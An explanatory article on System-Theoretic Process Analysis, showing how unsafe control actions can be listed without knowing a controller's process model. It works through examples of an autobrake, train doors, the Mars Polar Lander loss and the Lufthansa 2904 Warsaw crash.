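# Identifying unsafe control actions when a controller's process model is incomplete or unknown

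## The control loop, the process model and the unsafe control action

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method that engineers use to work out how a system could do harm, preferably before it is built. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it from the theory of accidents in her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012). Older methods, such as fault tree analysis, look for components that break and trace the consequences. STPA treats safety as a control problem. A pilot or software gives commands, and an accident can follow when a command is wrong for the situation, even if every part works as designed.

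A controller chooses its actions based on its process model, its internal representation of the situation. The model may omit something important or be wrong, and in a trained neural network it may exist in a form that nobody can read. How much of STPA still works in these cases depends on which steps need the process model.

The usual tutorial is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018). In *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) report that specialists from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and several other aviation bodies tried STPA on real systems and found flaws that independent teams using existing methods had overlooked. The findings are encouraging, but they rest largely on surveys of the participants and fall well short of a controlled comparison. John Thomas also co-wrote both the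 Handbook and the evaluation, and the report does not set FAA policy.

### A brake controller and its loop

The Handbook's main example is an airliner's automatic brake. A computer called the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU) can apply the wheel brakes without the pilots pressing the pedals. The crew arm this function, called Autobrake, in advance. It should then brake when the aircraft lands or when the crew reject a takeoff, that is, abandon it while still on the runway.

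In this example, Autobrake is the controller, and the controlled process is the wheels and, through them, the aircraft's motion along the runway. The control action is the command "brake". Feedback is the information the controller receives about the process, such as wheel speed. The process model is the set of assumptions the controller uses about the process, for instance that the aircraft has landed. The control algorithm is the rule that uses the process model to choose a command, in this case to brake if the aircraft has landed and the crew have armed the system.

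Leveson and Thomas describe the contents of a process model as beliefs, whether the controller is a machine or a person. In a brake computer, a belief can be just a stored value, such as a flag set to "landed" or "not landed". The computer sets the flag using switches that respond to weight on the wheels, and the flag can be wrong.

| What the brake computer must do | What its process model must contain | Feedback that could supply it |
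|---|---|---|
| Apply the brakes when the crew ask | Whether the crew are asking for braking | Brake pedal |
| Pulse the brakes in a skid | Whether the aircraft is skidding | Wheel speeds, inertial reference unit |
| Brake automatically on landing or rejected takeoff | Whether the aircraft has landed, or the crew have rejected the takeoff | Weight on wheels, throttle lever angle |

Designers can work through these columns from left to right, deciding what the controller is responsible for, then what information it needs, then which sensors could provide it. Designers choose the process model for this kind of controller, so an analyst can look it up.

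According to *Engineering a Safer World*, a process model must contain the current values of the process variables, the relationships that should hold among them and the ways in which the process can change. A simple thermostat needs only the room temperature, the set point and perhaps a few rules about how heating moves the temperature towards the set point, while air traffic control needs a great many variables. Some of this knowledge is hard to recognise as a belief. For example, many industrial controllers compute their output from the present error, the accumulated error and the rate at which the error is changing, with a tuned constant for each. Leveson and Thomas interpret those three constants as beliefs about how the process responds. If the constants are wrong, the controller may become unstable even though its program contains no false statement.

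*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives four conditions for controlling anything, taken from the cybernetician Ross Ashby. The controller must have a goal, a way of affecting the process, a way of finding out the state of the process, and a model of the process. A brake computer can have a sensible goal, working brakes and good sensors and still fail the last condition.

### The four steps

Step one defines the purpose of the analysis. The people with a stake in the system name the losses they want to avoid, such as deaths or damage to the aircraft, and the analysts then name the hazards. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. It has to be something the designers can influence: they cannot control the wind around a nuclear plant, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material into it. For aircraft on the ground,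 one hazard is coming too close to other objects. Leveson and Thomas break it down further, and three of the resulting sub-hazards matter for Autobrake:

- too little deceleration on landing, in a rejected takeoff or while taxiing
- deceleration during takeoff after the point called V1, the decision speed beyond which the crew should carry on with the takeoff
- too little acceleration during takeoff

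In step two the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram with the flight crew above the BSCU and the BSCU above the brakes. Downward arrows represent commands and upward arrows represent feedback. An arrow shows only that a channel exists, not that the brakes will respond as commanded or that the wheel-speed signal will be accurate.

The diagram can be rough at first. To begin the next step, Leveson and Thomas ask for at least one controller, one control action and one controlled process. They don't require feedback or a process model. They have early design work in mind, before anyone has chosen the sensors, and they see no reason to leave out information that is already available. The same minimum also lets an analyst start on a finished controller whose internal workings are unknown.

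Step three is to identify when each control action would be unsafe. Step four is to identify loss scenarios, which explain why a controller would give an unsafe command or why a correct command might not be carried out, as when Autobrake calls for braking but the hydraulic pressure is too low.

### What makes a control action unsafe

Leveson and Thomas define an unsafe control action (UCA) as a command that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. Withholding a command can also be a UCA. The definition includes context because whether a command such as "Brake" is dangerous depends on what the aircraft is doing. Engineers would not have included the command in the design if it were dangerous in every situation.

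Leveson and Thomas write each UCA in five parts. For example, when Autobrake provides the Brake command during a normal takeoff, the source is Autobrake, the type (one of four) is "provides", the control action is the Brake command, and the context is "during a normal takeoff". The fifth part is a link to the hazard, in this case deceleration after V1.

| Type of unsafe control action | Brake example | Hazard |
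|---|---|---|
| Not providing the command | Autobrake does not brake during the landing roll, although the crew have armed it | Too little deceleration |
| Providing the command | Autobrake brakes during a normal takeoff | Deceleration after V1, too little acceleration |
| Providing it too early, too late or out of order | Autobrake starts braking too long after touchdown | Too little deceleration |
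| Stopping it too soon or applying it too long | Autobrake stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to a safe taxi speed | Too little deceleration |

The type "providing" also covers a command of the wrong size or direction, such as braking too weakly on landing, or braking unevenly so that the aircraft swerves. Only commands that last for some time can stop too soon. If the designers replaced continuous braking with separate "start" and "stop" commands, the danger in the last row would still appear, but as a "stop" command given too early.

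Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete. A command can be missing, given when it should not be, or started or stopped at the wrong time, and it is hard to think of any other way it could go wrong. The types do not, however, cover the situations in which a command can go wrong. An analyst could work through all four and still overlook a particular phase of flight, so a more formal listing of contexts can help.

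The analysis assumes the worst case, so a UCA stays on the list even if the pilots or a backup system might prevent an accident. If Autobrake brakes early in a takeoff, the pilots may notice at once and switch off the BSCU, but they may also notice too late. Failing to brake on landing is still a UCA even though airliners may have an alternate braking system that bypasses the BSCU, because nobody would deliberately design an Autobrake that relied on the backup in this way. The analyst then turns each UCA into a constraint on the controller, for example that Autobrake must not provide the Brake command during a normal takeoff.

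### The context is the true state

It is tempting to write the controller's mistake into the UCA. Leveson and Thomas rule this out: the context must state the actual condition that makes the command unsafe, whatever the controller believes. They give this wording as correct:

> BSCU Autobrake provides Brake command during normal takeoff

and this as incorrect:

> BSCU Autobrake provides Brake command when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing

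Their reason is that the second version confuses a UCA with one of its causes. Braking on the takeoff run is dangerous whether the computer has mistaken the takeoff for a landing or has registered it correctly but follows a faulty rule. An analyst who starts from the mistaken belief may never look for the faulty rule.

The rule means that analysts can list unsafe control actions without knowing the controller's process model. They need to know the commands, the hazards and how an aircraft behaves on a runway. The list for Autobrake would be the same whether the controller contained a few relays or a neural network. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) follows the same order when applying the method to advanced AI systems, and does not try to establish causes while identifying unsafe control actions.

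A context may, however, include a state of the controller itself, as in the first row of the table, where the crew have armed Autobrake. That is still a fact about the system, but what Autobrake has recorded about the aircraft stays out of the UCA.

### Explaining the command

In step four, the analyst can no longer leave out the process model. If Autobrake does not brake during the landing roll, the computer may have failed, its control algorithm may be faulty, or another controller may have given it a bad command. The computer may also be working properly but with an incorrect process model. To explore that possibility, the analyst asks what the process model would have to contain for the control algorithm not to apply the brakes.

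The computer's process model may show that the aircraft has already stopped when it is still rolling. Leveson and Thomas point to the anti-skid function, which pulses the brakes. During the pulses the measured wheel speed may briefly reach zero, which the computer interprets as the aircraft being at rest. The process model may also show that the aircraft is still in the air, because no touchdown signal has arrived. Wheels that skim over a wet runway may turn too slowly to register a landing, filtering may delay the speed signal, a crosswind landing may produce conflicting air and ground indications, or a sensor may fail.

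Leveson and Thomas sort the reasons for a flawed process model into four groups:

- The controller receives incorrect feedback.
- It receives correct feedback but interprets it wrongly or ignores it, as with the momentary zero in wheel speed.
- It does not receive the feedback when needed, because the signal is late or never comes.
- The feedback it needs does not exist in the design.

They also describe less obvious ways a process model can become wrong. A controller may assume that its last command worked. Autobrake, for example, may not brake because it has recorded the aircraft as already braking. Default values can also be wrong. TCAS, the system that warns airline pilots of a possible collision, starts up with values that suit an aircraft on the ground, but pilots can restart it in flight. *Engineering a Safer World* identifies incompleteness as the most common source of inconsistency,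 which arises when a process model fails to define proper behaviour for some state or disturbance. Leveson accepts there that no model is complete in an absolute sense. The aim is a model complete enough that using it violates no safety constraint.

"Flawed process model" is therefore never a sufficient answer in step four. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to stop there, because the phrase doesn't identify anything a designer can fix, such as a filter that delays the wheel-speed signal.

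### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

An analyst who complains of an incomplete process model may mean any of three things, and they do different damage.

The controller's process model may be incomplete or wrong, which is a system fault of the kind STPA is partly meant to find. The analyst can still carry out step three, because the contexts come from the real runway, and then has to find and explain the flaw in step four. This is feasible with conventional software, because each context in the list of UCAs identifies something the controller has to get right, and the analyst can check whether the design gives it a variable and a source of feedback. The flaw affects step three only if the analyst takes the contexts from the software's own variables, since the analysis will then omit whatever the programmers left out.

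A process model may also exist but be impossible to read. If the manufacturer replaced Autobrake's written rules with a neural network trained on thousands of landings, step three would again be unaffected. In step four, Thomas has the analyst complete sentences of the form "Controller incorrectly believes A because …", but nobody would know what to put for A. The analyst could still say that a wheel skimming over water sends a misleading speed, but could not tell from the network's design whether it would brake anyway. *RL-STPA* (2026), an adaptation of the method for controllers that learn by trial and error, observes that the steps of STPA map clearly onto engineered components in traditional systems, but that analysts must reinterpret them for trained networks.

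The difficulty already exists with human controllers, because no one can read a pilot's mental model from a drawing either. Leveson and Thomas list common sources of confusion for human controllers, such as losing track of the automation's mode, and strongly recommend bringing in human factors experts. That works because people have studied human error for a long time, whereas there is no such body of experience for a newly trained network.

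Finally, the analyst may not fully know the controlled process. This weakens step three, and also step one if a hazard goes unrecognised. In an example from the Handbook's longer table of brake UCAs, Autobrake should brake the wheels after takeoff because wheels that are still spinning can damage equipment as the landing gear retracts. An analyst who thinks of brakes only as a way to stop on a runway would not think to ask about braking after takeoff. The UCA would be missing from the list, so step four would not explain it and the designers would receive no constraint to prevent it.

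Analysts are likely to be unaware of the same facts that are missing from the controller's process model. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson notes that designers who have not anticipated a situation may also fail to anticipate what information an operator would need in it. The same applies to software controllers. If the analysts also specified the controller, or learned about the process from the same documents as the people who did, one missing fact can leave the controller without a variable and the analysis without the context that would have exposed the omission.

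## Train doors: listing unsafe commands, and what a missing variable does

An analyst who lists Autobrake's unsafe commands has to think of the situations unaided, and may forget one. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) turns much of that work into a procedure that a computer can carry out. Its example is an automatic train door controller. The example is small enough that we can write it out in full, then deliberately remove one of the facts it depends on.

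### From hazards to variables

Thomas wants to prevent three kinds of accident: a person falls out of the train, a closing door hits somebody, or people cannot leave the train in an emergency. He names three hazards:

- H-1: the doors close on a person in the doorway
- H-2: the doors open when the train is not in a station or not aligned with a platform
- H-3: passengers or staff cannot get out during an emergency

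None of these hazards concerns delay. If the doors stay shut at an ordinary stop, passengers miss their station, but Thomas marks this as not hazardous. A railway that wanted to prevent this could add a fourth hazard, and keeping the doors shut would then count as unsafe.

The controller has four commands: open the doors, stop opening them, close them and stop closing them. Thomas writes each hazardous control action as (S, T, CA, C), for controller, type, control action and context. These are the first four of the five parts the Handbook uses to describe an unsafe control action. For example, the train door controller (S) provides (T) the "open doors" command (CA) while the train is moving (C).

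Thomas needs only two types of unsafe control action, "provided" and "not provided", while the Handbook has four. Thomas covers timing by asking, for each context, whether the command would be hazardous if it came too early or too late, and treats stopping too soon as a "stop opening" command given at the wrong time.

A context gives values to one or more variables, with only one value for each. For example, train motion is a variable whose values are "moving" and "stopped". A combination of the four items is a hazardous control action only if it causes one of the listed hazards.

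The variables come from the hazards. H-1 is about people in the doorway, so the state of the doorway is a variable. H-2 adds the train's position and motion, and H-3 adds whether there is an emergency. Thomas derives the variables this way because a controller can't be designed to act safely if it lacks the facts that make up the hazards. The same variables are therefore both the columns of the analyst's table and the minimum contents of the controller's process model.

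Finding the variables takes some judgement, even in this small example. H-2 does not mention movement, and a train rolling slowly past a platform is in a station and may be aligned for a moment. Thomas still counts opening the doors of a moving train under H-2. Any engineer would do the same, but a program that only searched the hazards for key words would not identify train motion as a variable. Someone also has to choose the values for each variable. Engineers can pick a speed below which a train counts as stopped, but they may have to learn from data where an insulin dose becomes dangerous.

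### The eight contexts for opening the doors

Thomas shortens his tables by writing "doesn't matter" wherever a variable makes no difference. A full table would have 8 contexts, because train motion, emergency and position have two values each (2 × 2 × 2).

| Train motion | Emergency | Position | Is opening hazardous? | Is not opening hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | At platform | Yes (H-2) | No |
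| Moving | No | Away from platform | Yes (H-2) | No |
| Moving | Yes | At platform | Yes (H-2) | No |
| Moving | Yes | Away from platform | Yes (H-2) | No |
| Stopped | No | At platform | No | Only if somebody is in the doorway (H-1) |
| Stopped | No | Away from platform | Yes (H-2) | No |
| Stopped | Yes | At platform | Only if too late (H-3) | Yes (H-3) |
| Stopped | Yes | Away from platform | Only if too late (H-3) | Yes (H-3) |

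At an ordinary platform stop, failing to open the doors is hazardous only if they have closed on somebody. Thomas therefore adds the state of the doorway to his table for cases where the open command is not given, although three other variables were enough to judge when giving it is hazardous.

Some of the entries contain a hidden decision. If there is a fire on a moving train, it is not obvious whether the doors should open at once or stay shut until the train stops. Thomas keeps them shut, assuming that passengers can walk through to another car, which depends on the train's design and not on the door controller. When a train has stopped away from a platform in an emergency, opening the doors causes H-2 as he worded it, while keeping them shut causes H-3. He enters opening as not hazardous because people need to get out. That is sensible, but he has treated H-3 as worse than H-2 without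 saying so.

Thomas also provides a formal check for such conflicts. He defines a function R, which is true in every context where the controller must give the command and false elsewhere. R has to meet two conditions:

- if giving the command in a context causes a hazard, R is false there
- if withholding the command in a context causes a hazard, R is true there

If both giving and withholding the command are hazardous in the same context, no R can meet both conditions, and the design or its requirements contain a flaw. Software can find these conflicts, but engineers have to resolve them. The software can then generate the requirements, such as one to open the doors whenever the train is stopped and there is an emergency.

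### Deleting "emergency"

The table makes it easy to try an experiment that is not in Thomas's work. Suppose we remove "emergency" from the list of variables, leaving only four contexts, while the railway stays the same and trains still occasionally catch fire.

| Train motion | Position | Is opening hazardous? | Is not opening hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | At platform | Yes | No |
| Moving | Away from platform | Yes | No |
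| Stopped | At platform | No | Yes in an emergency, otherwise only if somebody is in the doorway |
| Stopped | Away from platform | Yes, except in an emergency | No, except in an emergency |

Leaving out the emergency variable changes nothing for a moving train. It does little harm at a platform, because a controller that always opens the doors there will also open them in an emergency. It causes a problem when a train has stopped away from a platform. A train waiting at a red signal in a tunnel is now in the same context as a train standing in that tunnel with smoke in the cars, even though opening the doors endangers passengers in the first case and keeping them shut endangers passengers in the second.

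An engineer looking at this table would probably write the rule "never open away from a platform". It follows directly from H-2 and would pass any test of ordinary stops. In the smoke-filled train, the rule would trap the passengers (H-3), even though the controller had correct readings for motion and position and followed its specification. Opening the doors whenever the train stops would instead let people step out onto the track at every red signal.

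A better control algorithm would not help, because R can depend only on variables that the controller has. R must therefore have the same value for both trains, but it needs to be false for the waiting train and true for the burning one. The designers would have to give the controller another source of information, such as a smoke detector, or let somebody else open the doors, for example with a manual release.

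How badly this affects the hazard analysis depends on whether the analysts have also left out the variable. If only the controller lacks it, the analysts still have all eight contexts and can see that an input is missing.

If the analysts have overlooked the missing variable too, the outcome depends on how they fill in the row for a train stopped away from a platform. An analyst who assumes the worst case and remembers H-3 will mark both opening and not opening as hazardous. Thomas's check will then show a conflict, and investigating it will probably reveal the missing variable. An analyst who pictures an ordinary signal stop will mark only opening as hazardous, and the check will show no conflict.

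In that case, the analysts can still notice that H-3 is on the list of hazards but no row of the table leads to it. Leveson and Thomas also recommend checking that each unsafe control action matches a hazard, because one that matches none may mean the analysts missed a hazard. Neither check helps if "emergency" is missing because nobody thought of H-3.

### What the list can and cannot guarantee

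Thomas generates his list by combining every controller, command and type with every context. For "open doors" and the three variables, this gives 8 contexts × 2 types = 16 candidates. Seven of them are hazardous, and one depends on whether somebody is in the doorway. All four commands give 64 candidates, or 128 with the doorway included.

Thomas calls the generated list a superset of the actual hazardous control actions. He describes the engineers' remaining task as "essentially a trimming exercise", in which they remove the harmless combinations and never need to add any. This is true for any hazardous action that the listed variables can describe, since the list contains every combination of their values.

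The deletion exercise shows that Thomas's claim may be of little use when a variable is missing. With four contexts, the program would still generate the candidate "doors not opened while the train is stopped away from a platform". That candidate covers the behaviour that traps the passengers, but it also covers every harmless wait at a red signal, so a team trimming the list would have good reason to cross it off. If they did, Thomas's claim would still be formally correct, but the designers would never receive the constraint they needed.

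Badly chosen values cause the same problem. A long train at a short platform can have its front doors at the platform and its back doors beyond it, which a variable with only the values "at platform" and "away from platform" cannot express. The commands can also be too coarse. Many trains have doors on both sides, and a single "open doors" command does not distinguish the platform side from the track side. People have to supply five inputs to Thomas's procedure: the hazards, the controllers, their commands, the variables and the values. The resulting list of unsafe commands is complete only relative to those inputs.

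The Handbook's four types are provably complete, but that does not help with a missing variable either. When the controller traps passengers in the smoke, the unsafe control action is of the simplest type, a command not provided. An analyst could accept both the completeness claim and Thomas's claim, apply them correctly, and still miss this unsafe control action.

The table grows too quickly to include every variable that could matter. The number of contexts is the product of the numbers of values each variable can take, so *n* two-valued variables give 2ⁿ contexts. Four variables give 16, ten give 1,024 and twenty give more than a million. Merging rows helps, and Thomas reduces the eight contexts for giving the open command to five. But to merge two rows, somebody must already know that the variable makes no difference there. Taking variables only from the hazards also keeps the table short,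 but leaves out any fact that nobody connected with a hazard.

Thomas reports that on real systems, including spacecraft, air transport and missile defence, the approach uncovered safety requirements that engineers had never considered during normal development. This is good evidence that a systematic list catches things engineers overlook. It does not show how many hazardous actions the list itself leaves out, because the reported successes include only what the approach found.

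### Starting before there is a design

Engineers can use Thomas's procedure before the controller is finished. They usually know the hazards and the main commands well before the detailed design, and they can derive the variables from the hazards. At the very start of a project, though, they may have only a concept of operations, a document that describes in ordinary language how people will use the system.

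Cody Fleming developed a method for this stage, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), at MIT. The original account is his doctoral thesis, *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (Fleming, 2015). In *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts*, Fleming and Leveson (2015) applied the method to Trajectory-Based Operations, a US Federal Aviation Administration plan for each aircraft to follow an agreed path through space and time, which software would largely compute.

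The analyst first names the losses and hazards, as in ordinary STPA, and then works through the document passage by passage. For each passage, they identify the main subject, decide whether it acts as a controller, an actuator, a sensor or a controlled process, describe what it does in that role and record the reasons. One passage in the air traffic plan covers conformance, or how closely an aircraft keeps to its agreed trajectory. Onboard equipment compares the aircraft's actual position, altitude and timing with the intended ones. Fleming and Leveson classify this monitoring as a sensor and place the quantities it compares in the process model for flying the aircraft. After the last passage, the analyst joins the resulting loops into a control structure.

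The next task is to look for faults in that structure. Nobody may be responsible for preventing a hazard, or one responsibility may conflict with another. A control loop may lack a proper goal, a means of acting or the necessary feedback. Several controllers may give conflicting commands or have inconsistent process models.

In the air traffic plan, Fleming and Leveson found a conflict between two duties of air traffic controllers, who must keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart en route and keep each aircraft on its trajectory. If another aircraft is in the way, an instruction to return to the trajectory fulfils the second duty but violates the first. This resembles the train door case. The instruction is safe only if the path is clear, which the conformance measurements cannot show because they describe only one aircraft and its plan.

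Fleming and Leveson turn this into requirements. Keeping aircraft apart must take precedence over conformance in all procedures, algorithms and displays, and if separation and conformance alerts occur together, the separation alert must be more prominent. They also note that an aircraft could receive approved trajectories from both air traffic control and its airline's operations centre. They suggest changing the control structure, for instance by ending the airline's part in the negotiations once a flight is active.

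They compare these results with an earlier conventional analysis of the same plan, which listed "human error" as the cause of a controller's mistake. For software, it listed "software error" as the cause and extensive testing as the remedy. Designers can do much more with a rule about which duty comes first. However, STECA's developers made this comparison themselves, and they present only sample results.

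STECA can begin earlier than Thomas's tables because it builds the control structure, including some of the process-model variables, from a document. It is good at finding passages that contradict each other and hazards that nobody is responsible for. But the document won't mention a fact about the world that its writers never considered, so the analyst has to supply it from a well-chosen hazard or from personal knowledge.

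### Harel's objection: surprises in operation

Harel (2026) argues in *STPD* that this kind of gap is unavoidable. He says STPA assumes that engineers can identify most hazardous scenarios, and the constraints that prevent them, during design. He thinks this no longer holds where conditions keep changing, AI-based components alter their behaviour, and people and machines form different pictures of the same situation. He also points to the exponential growth in the number of states, and concludes that nobody can map all the unsafe control actions of a complex system in advance.

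One of his examples is a friendly-fire accident near Kandahar in 2001. Somebody replaced the battery of a GPS unit, which reset it to navigation mode and changed the coordinates from those of a Taliban target to those of the unit itself. The unit still worked, but it was in a mode for finding one's own position while its users were directing an attack.

Harel's alternative, system-theoretic process design (STPD), adds checks during operation. Designers define a limited number of scenarios, each with its own permitted actions, and the system explicitly records which scenario is active. It continually checks whether its components are in modes that fit. If they don't, it suspends normal operation until they agree again. If it cannot confidently match the situation to any scenario, it enters a safe mode that allows only conservative actions. INCOSE's *INSIGHT*, a magazine for practising systems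 engineers, published the proposal in June 2026.

A defender of STPA can answer that a safety constraint covers many unforeseen causes without listing them. "The doors must not open while the train is moving" applies whether the cause is a software fault, a confused guard or something nobody has imagined. A new cause of a known dangerous state therefore undermines the list of unsafe commands much less than a new fact that determines whether a state is dangerous.

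The defender can add that people also write Harel's scenarios at design time and can leave things out. Suppose the designers of a train define the scenarios "running", "station stop" and "evacuation", and smoke fills a train that has stopped in a tunnel. A check during operation might detect that a "running" train has been standing still for too long, even though nobody had thought of smoke. A table drawn up in advance cannot do that, so Harel has a point here. But the system would then go into its safe mode, and when a train is away from a platform, neither opening the doors nor keeping them shut is always the safer action. Unless somebody has worked out beforehand what to do, the check can at most call a person.

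Harel acknowledges several limits. His framework depends heavily on well-defined scenarios, does not solve the problem of software bugs or faulty sensors, and still needs formal development and testing on real systems. It also makes the analysis more complex, although one of his main complaints about STPA is the size of its analysis.

His objection applies most strongly to the more ambitious claims made for STPA. Leveson and Thomas write that it can identify early the "unknown unknowns" that engineers previously found only in operation. Thomas's experience with real systems supports this claim if it covers only some of them, but the train doors example refutes it if it covers all of them. However, Leveson and Thomas describe the analysis as iterative, with earlier results open to revision as more information becomes available, and their Handbook has a chapter on using STPA to find early signs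 of increasing risk.

Such a revision can take a lot of work. If the railway learned about smoke in tunnels from an incident and added "emergency" to the four-row table, every row would split in two. The engineers would then have to reconsider entries they had already marked safe, including the one that led them to keep the doors shut.

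## Mars Polar Lander and Lufthansa 2904: commands that followed from a false belief

The train door controller went wrong because it had no variable for an emergency, but a controller can also have the right variable and store the wrong value in it. This happened in the loss of a Mars lander in 1999 and the crash of an airliner in Warsaw in 1993, where the variable was whether the craft was on the ground. The lander's computer recorded a landing while the craft was still in the air, and the airliner's computers failed to register that the plane had landed.

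### A landing recorded 1,500 metres up

NASA permanently lost contact with the Mars Polar Lander when it reached Mars on 3 December 1999. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the investigators had to work from its design. The main account is *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission for NASA. The board had little doubt that premature engine shutdown was the probable cause, though it could not rule out others.

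The lander was to come down first on a parachute and then on its engines. At about 1,500 metres, while still on the parachute, it unfolded three legs, each with a magnetic sensor that switched on when the leg touched the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the designers let a signal from any one leg stop them.

The sensors also tended to switch on for a moment as the legs unfolded. Engineers knew about this, and the software was supposed to ignore such signals. But JPL found that the written requirement did not specifically describe them, and the programmers did not allow for them properly. The fault then developed in four steps:

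1. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds. After two "on" readings in a row, it stored the value "true" for that leg, meaning that the leg had touched down.
2. When the sensor switched off again, the software left the stored value at "true".
3. When the radar measured a height of 40 metres, the software checked whether any sensor was still on. A sensor that was on at that height had to be faulty, and the software would have disregarded it. The sensors had switched off long before, so they all passed.
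4. The software was now free to stop the engines. It found the stored "true" and stopped them at once.

The lander was descending at about 13 metres per second at that point. It would have hit the ground at about 22 metres per second instead of the planned 2.4, according to *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, published by SpaceNews. Engineers working on the next lander, planned for 2001, fixed the program with one line that resets the stored value to "false" before each new check.

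Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, quotes the board's figures for false touchdown signals in two leg tests on the 2001 lander. The signals lasted 12, 26.5 and 7.3 milliseconds in one test and 16, 12 and 25 milliseconds in the other. A signal longer than 10 milliseconds can cover two readings, and one longer than 20 always does. Each test produced a signal longer than 20 milliseconds, so the original software would have recorded a touchdown in both.

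Lockheed Martin, which built the lander, had tested the legs before launch. According to Spaceflight Now, a news site, the touchdown sensors were wired incorrectly during that test and produced no signals. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) adds that engineers corrected the wiring but did not repeat the full test.

### Nine seconds on a wet runway

Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt, landed in Warsaw on 14 September 1993 with 70 people on board. Earlier flights had reported wind shear, a sudden change in wind along the approach, so the pilots flew about 20 knots faster than usual, as their manual allowed. The tailwind at touchdown was 18 knots, above the limit of 10 knots, and heavy rain had left water on the runway.

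The official account is the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994). The pilots had banked right to counter a crosswind, and the right main wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left leg did not register contact until nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then, the computers prevented two of the three braking devices from operating.

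| Device | What it does | Condition for using it |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Panels on the wings that reduce lift and press the wheels onto the runway | At least 6,300 kg on each main leg, or wheels on both main legs turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Redirect engine thrust to slow the aircraft | At least 6,300 kg on each main leg |
| Wheel brakes | Slow the wheels | Sufficient wheel speed (the report gives two versions) |

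At such a high speed, the wings were still carrying much of the aircraft's weight, and the bank put most of the remaining load on the right leg, so the left leg stayed below 6,300 kg. The crew could not override the computers.

The pilot also tried the wheel brakes right after the first contact, and when they did not work, he asked the captain to help. The Warsaw commission gives conflicting explanations of why they did not work. In its history of the flight, it writes that the brakes depended on a wheel speed of 72 knots. In its description of the braking system, it writes that this condition did not apply to the brakes and gives a different threshold, 0.8 times a reference speed calculated by the brake computer. According to the commission, the brakes began to work about four seconds after the left landing gear registered contact.

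The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots, hit an embankment 90 metres further on and caught fire. The captain in the right-hand seat and one passenger died, and 51 people suffered serious injuries.

The commission blamed the accident on the crew's decisions to continue the landing despite the tailwind, high speed and late touchdown, when they could still have climbed away and tried again. It listed the braking logic as a contributing factor, along with a manual that did not explain how much extra runway a faster landing needs.

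A rough calculation suggests that the aircraft could have stopped on the runway without the delay. After the left leg registered, the aircraft decelerated at an average of about 2.1 m/s². At that rate, it would have needed about 1,820 metres to stop from its speed of 170 knots at first contact, when 2,030 metres of runway remained. Nine seconds later, it needed about 1,500 metres and had 1,275. The calculation assumes that all the braking devices would have started immediately and worked as well at the higher speed, which is optimistic on a flooded runway.

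### Why a looser test has a price

Airbus later lowered the threshold from 6.3 to 2 tons on each leg, according to *A new approach to software safety using STPA* (Thomas, 2018). The Warsaw commission had recommended that Airbus look into a different change, giving the crew a way to use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency regardless of what the computers had registered.

A test for "landed" can go wrong in two directions:

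| | Computer records a landing while the craft is in the air | Computer records no landing after the craft has landed |
|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander | The engines stop too early and the lander falls | The engines keep firing and the lander may tip over |
| Airbus A320 | The spoilers or reversers could operate in flight | The aircraft brakes too late |
| Effect of loosening the test | More likely | Less likely |

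The 2-ton test detects every landing that the 6.3-ton test would have detected, plus some lightly loaded ones. But it also registers a landing in any other situation where both legs carry between 2 and 6.3 tons. For example, an aircraft may bounce and be back in the air by the time the spoilers extend. With the same sensors, lowering the threshold can reduce missed landings, but it can't reduce the risk of false detections and may increase it. On an airliner the added risk may be small, because the wheels carry no load in normal flight.

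The two designs sat at opposite ends of this scale. The lander's computer accepted a signal from any one of its three legs, which protected it against tipping over. The A320's computers required sufficient load on both main legs before they released the reversers, which protected against using them in flight. Each test made the opposite error more likely. The lander probably registered touchdown before it had landed, and the A320 registered it late.

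A stricter test would have left the lander less time to stop its engines. If the software had waited for four "on" readings in a row, it would have rejected all six of the measured signals, because 26.5 milliseconds can cover at most three readings. But the fourth reading would have come 30 to 40 milliseconds after a real touchdown, leaving only 10 to 20 of the permitted 50 milliseconds for stopping the engines.

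The 2001 correction avoids this trade-off by using more information. The false signals occur when the legs unfold, at about 1,500 metres, and the software cannot stop the engines until the radar has measured 40 metres, so clearing the stored value removes the old signals without delaying the response to a real touchdown.

Changing the threshold also doesn't help if the sensors are damaged. Thomas describes the 2008 crash of a Learjet 60 business jet in South Carolina, which killed four people. The jet's tyres disintegrated during takeoff and damaged the sensors on the landing gear. When the pilots tried to stop, the computer treated the aircraft as airborne, kept the reversers shut and increased thrust.

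### Four places to look for a cause

For step four, the Handbook lists ways a process model can become wrong, but practitioners found searching for scenarios less orderly than searching for unsafe control actions (UCAs). In response, *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) divides scenarios into four classes by where in the control loop the problem arises. Its worked example is the lander, with the UCA "Thruster Controller provides Disable-Thruster Cmd when lander is in the air". Its templates for a command that a controller fails to give also fit the A320.

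| Class | The lander's engines stop in the air | The A320's reversers stay shut after landing |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe controller behaviour | The sensors correctly show that the lander is in the air, but the computer commands a shutdown | The sensors correctly show that the aircraft has landed, but the computer does not release the reversers |
| Unsafe feedback | The lander is in the air, but the sensors do not show it | The aircraft has landed, but the sensors do not show it |
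| Unsafe control execution | The computer does not command a shutdown, but the engines receive the command | The computer releases the reversers, but they do not receive the command |
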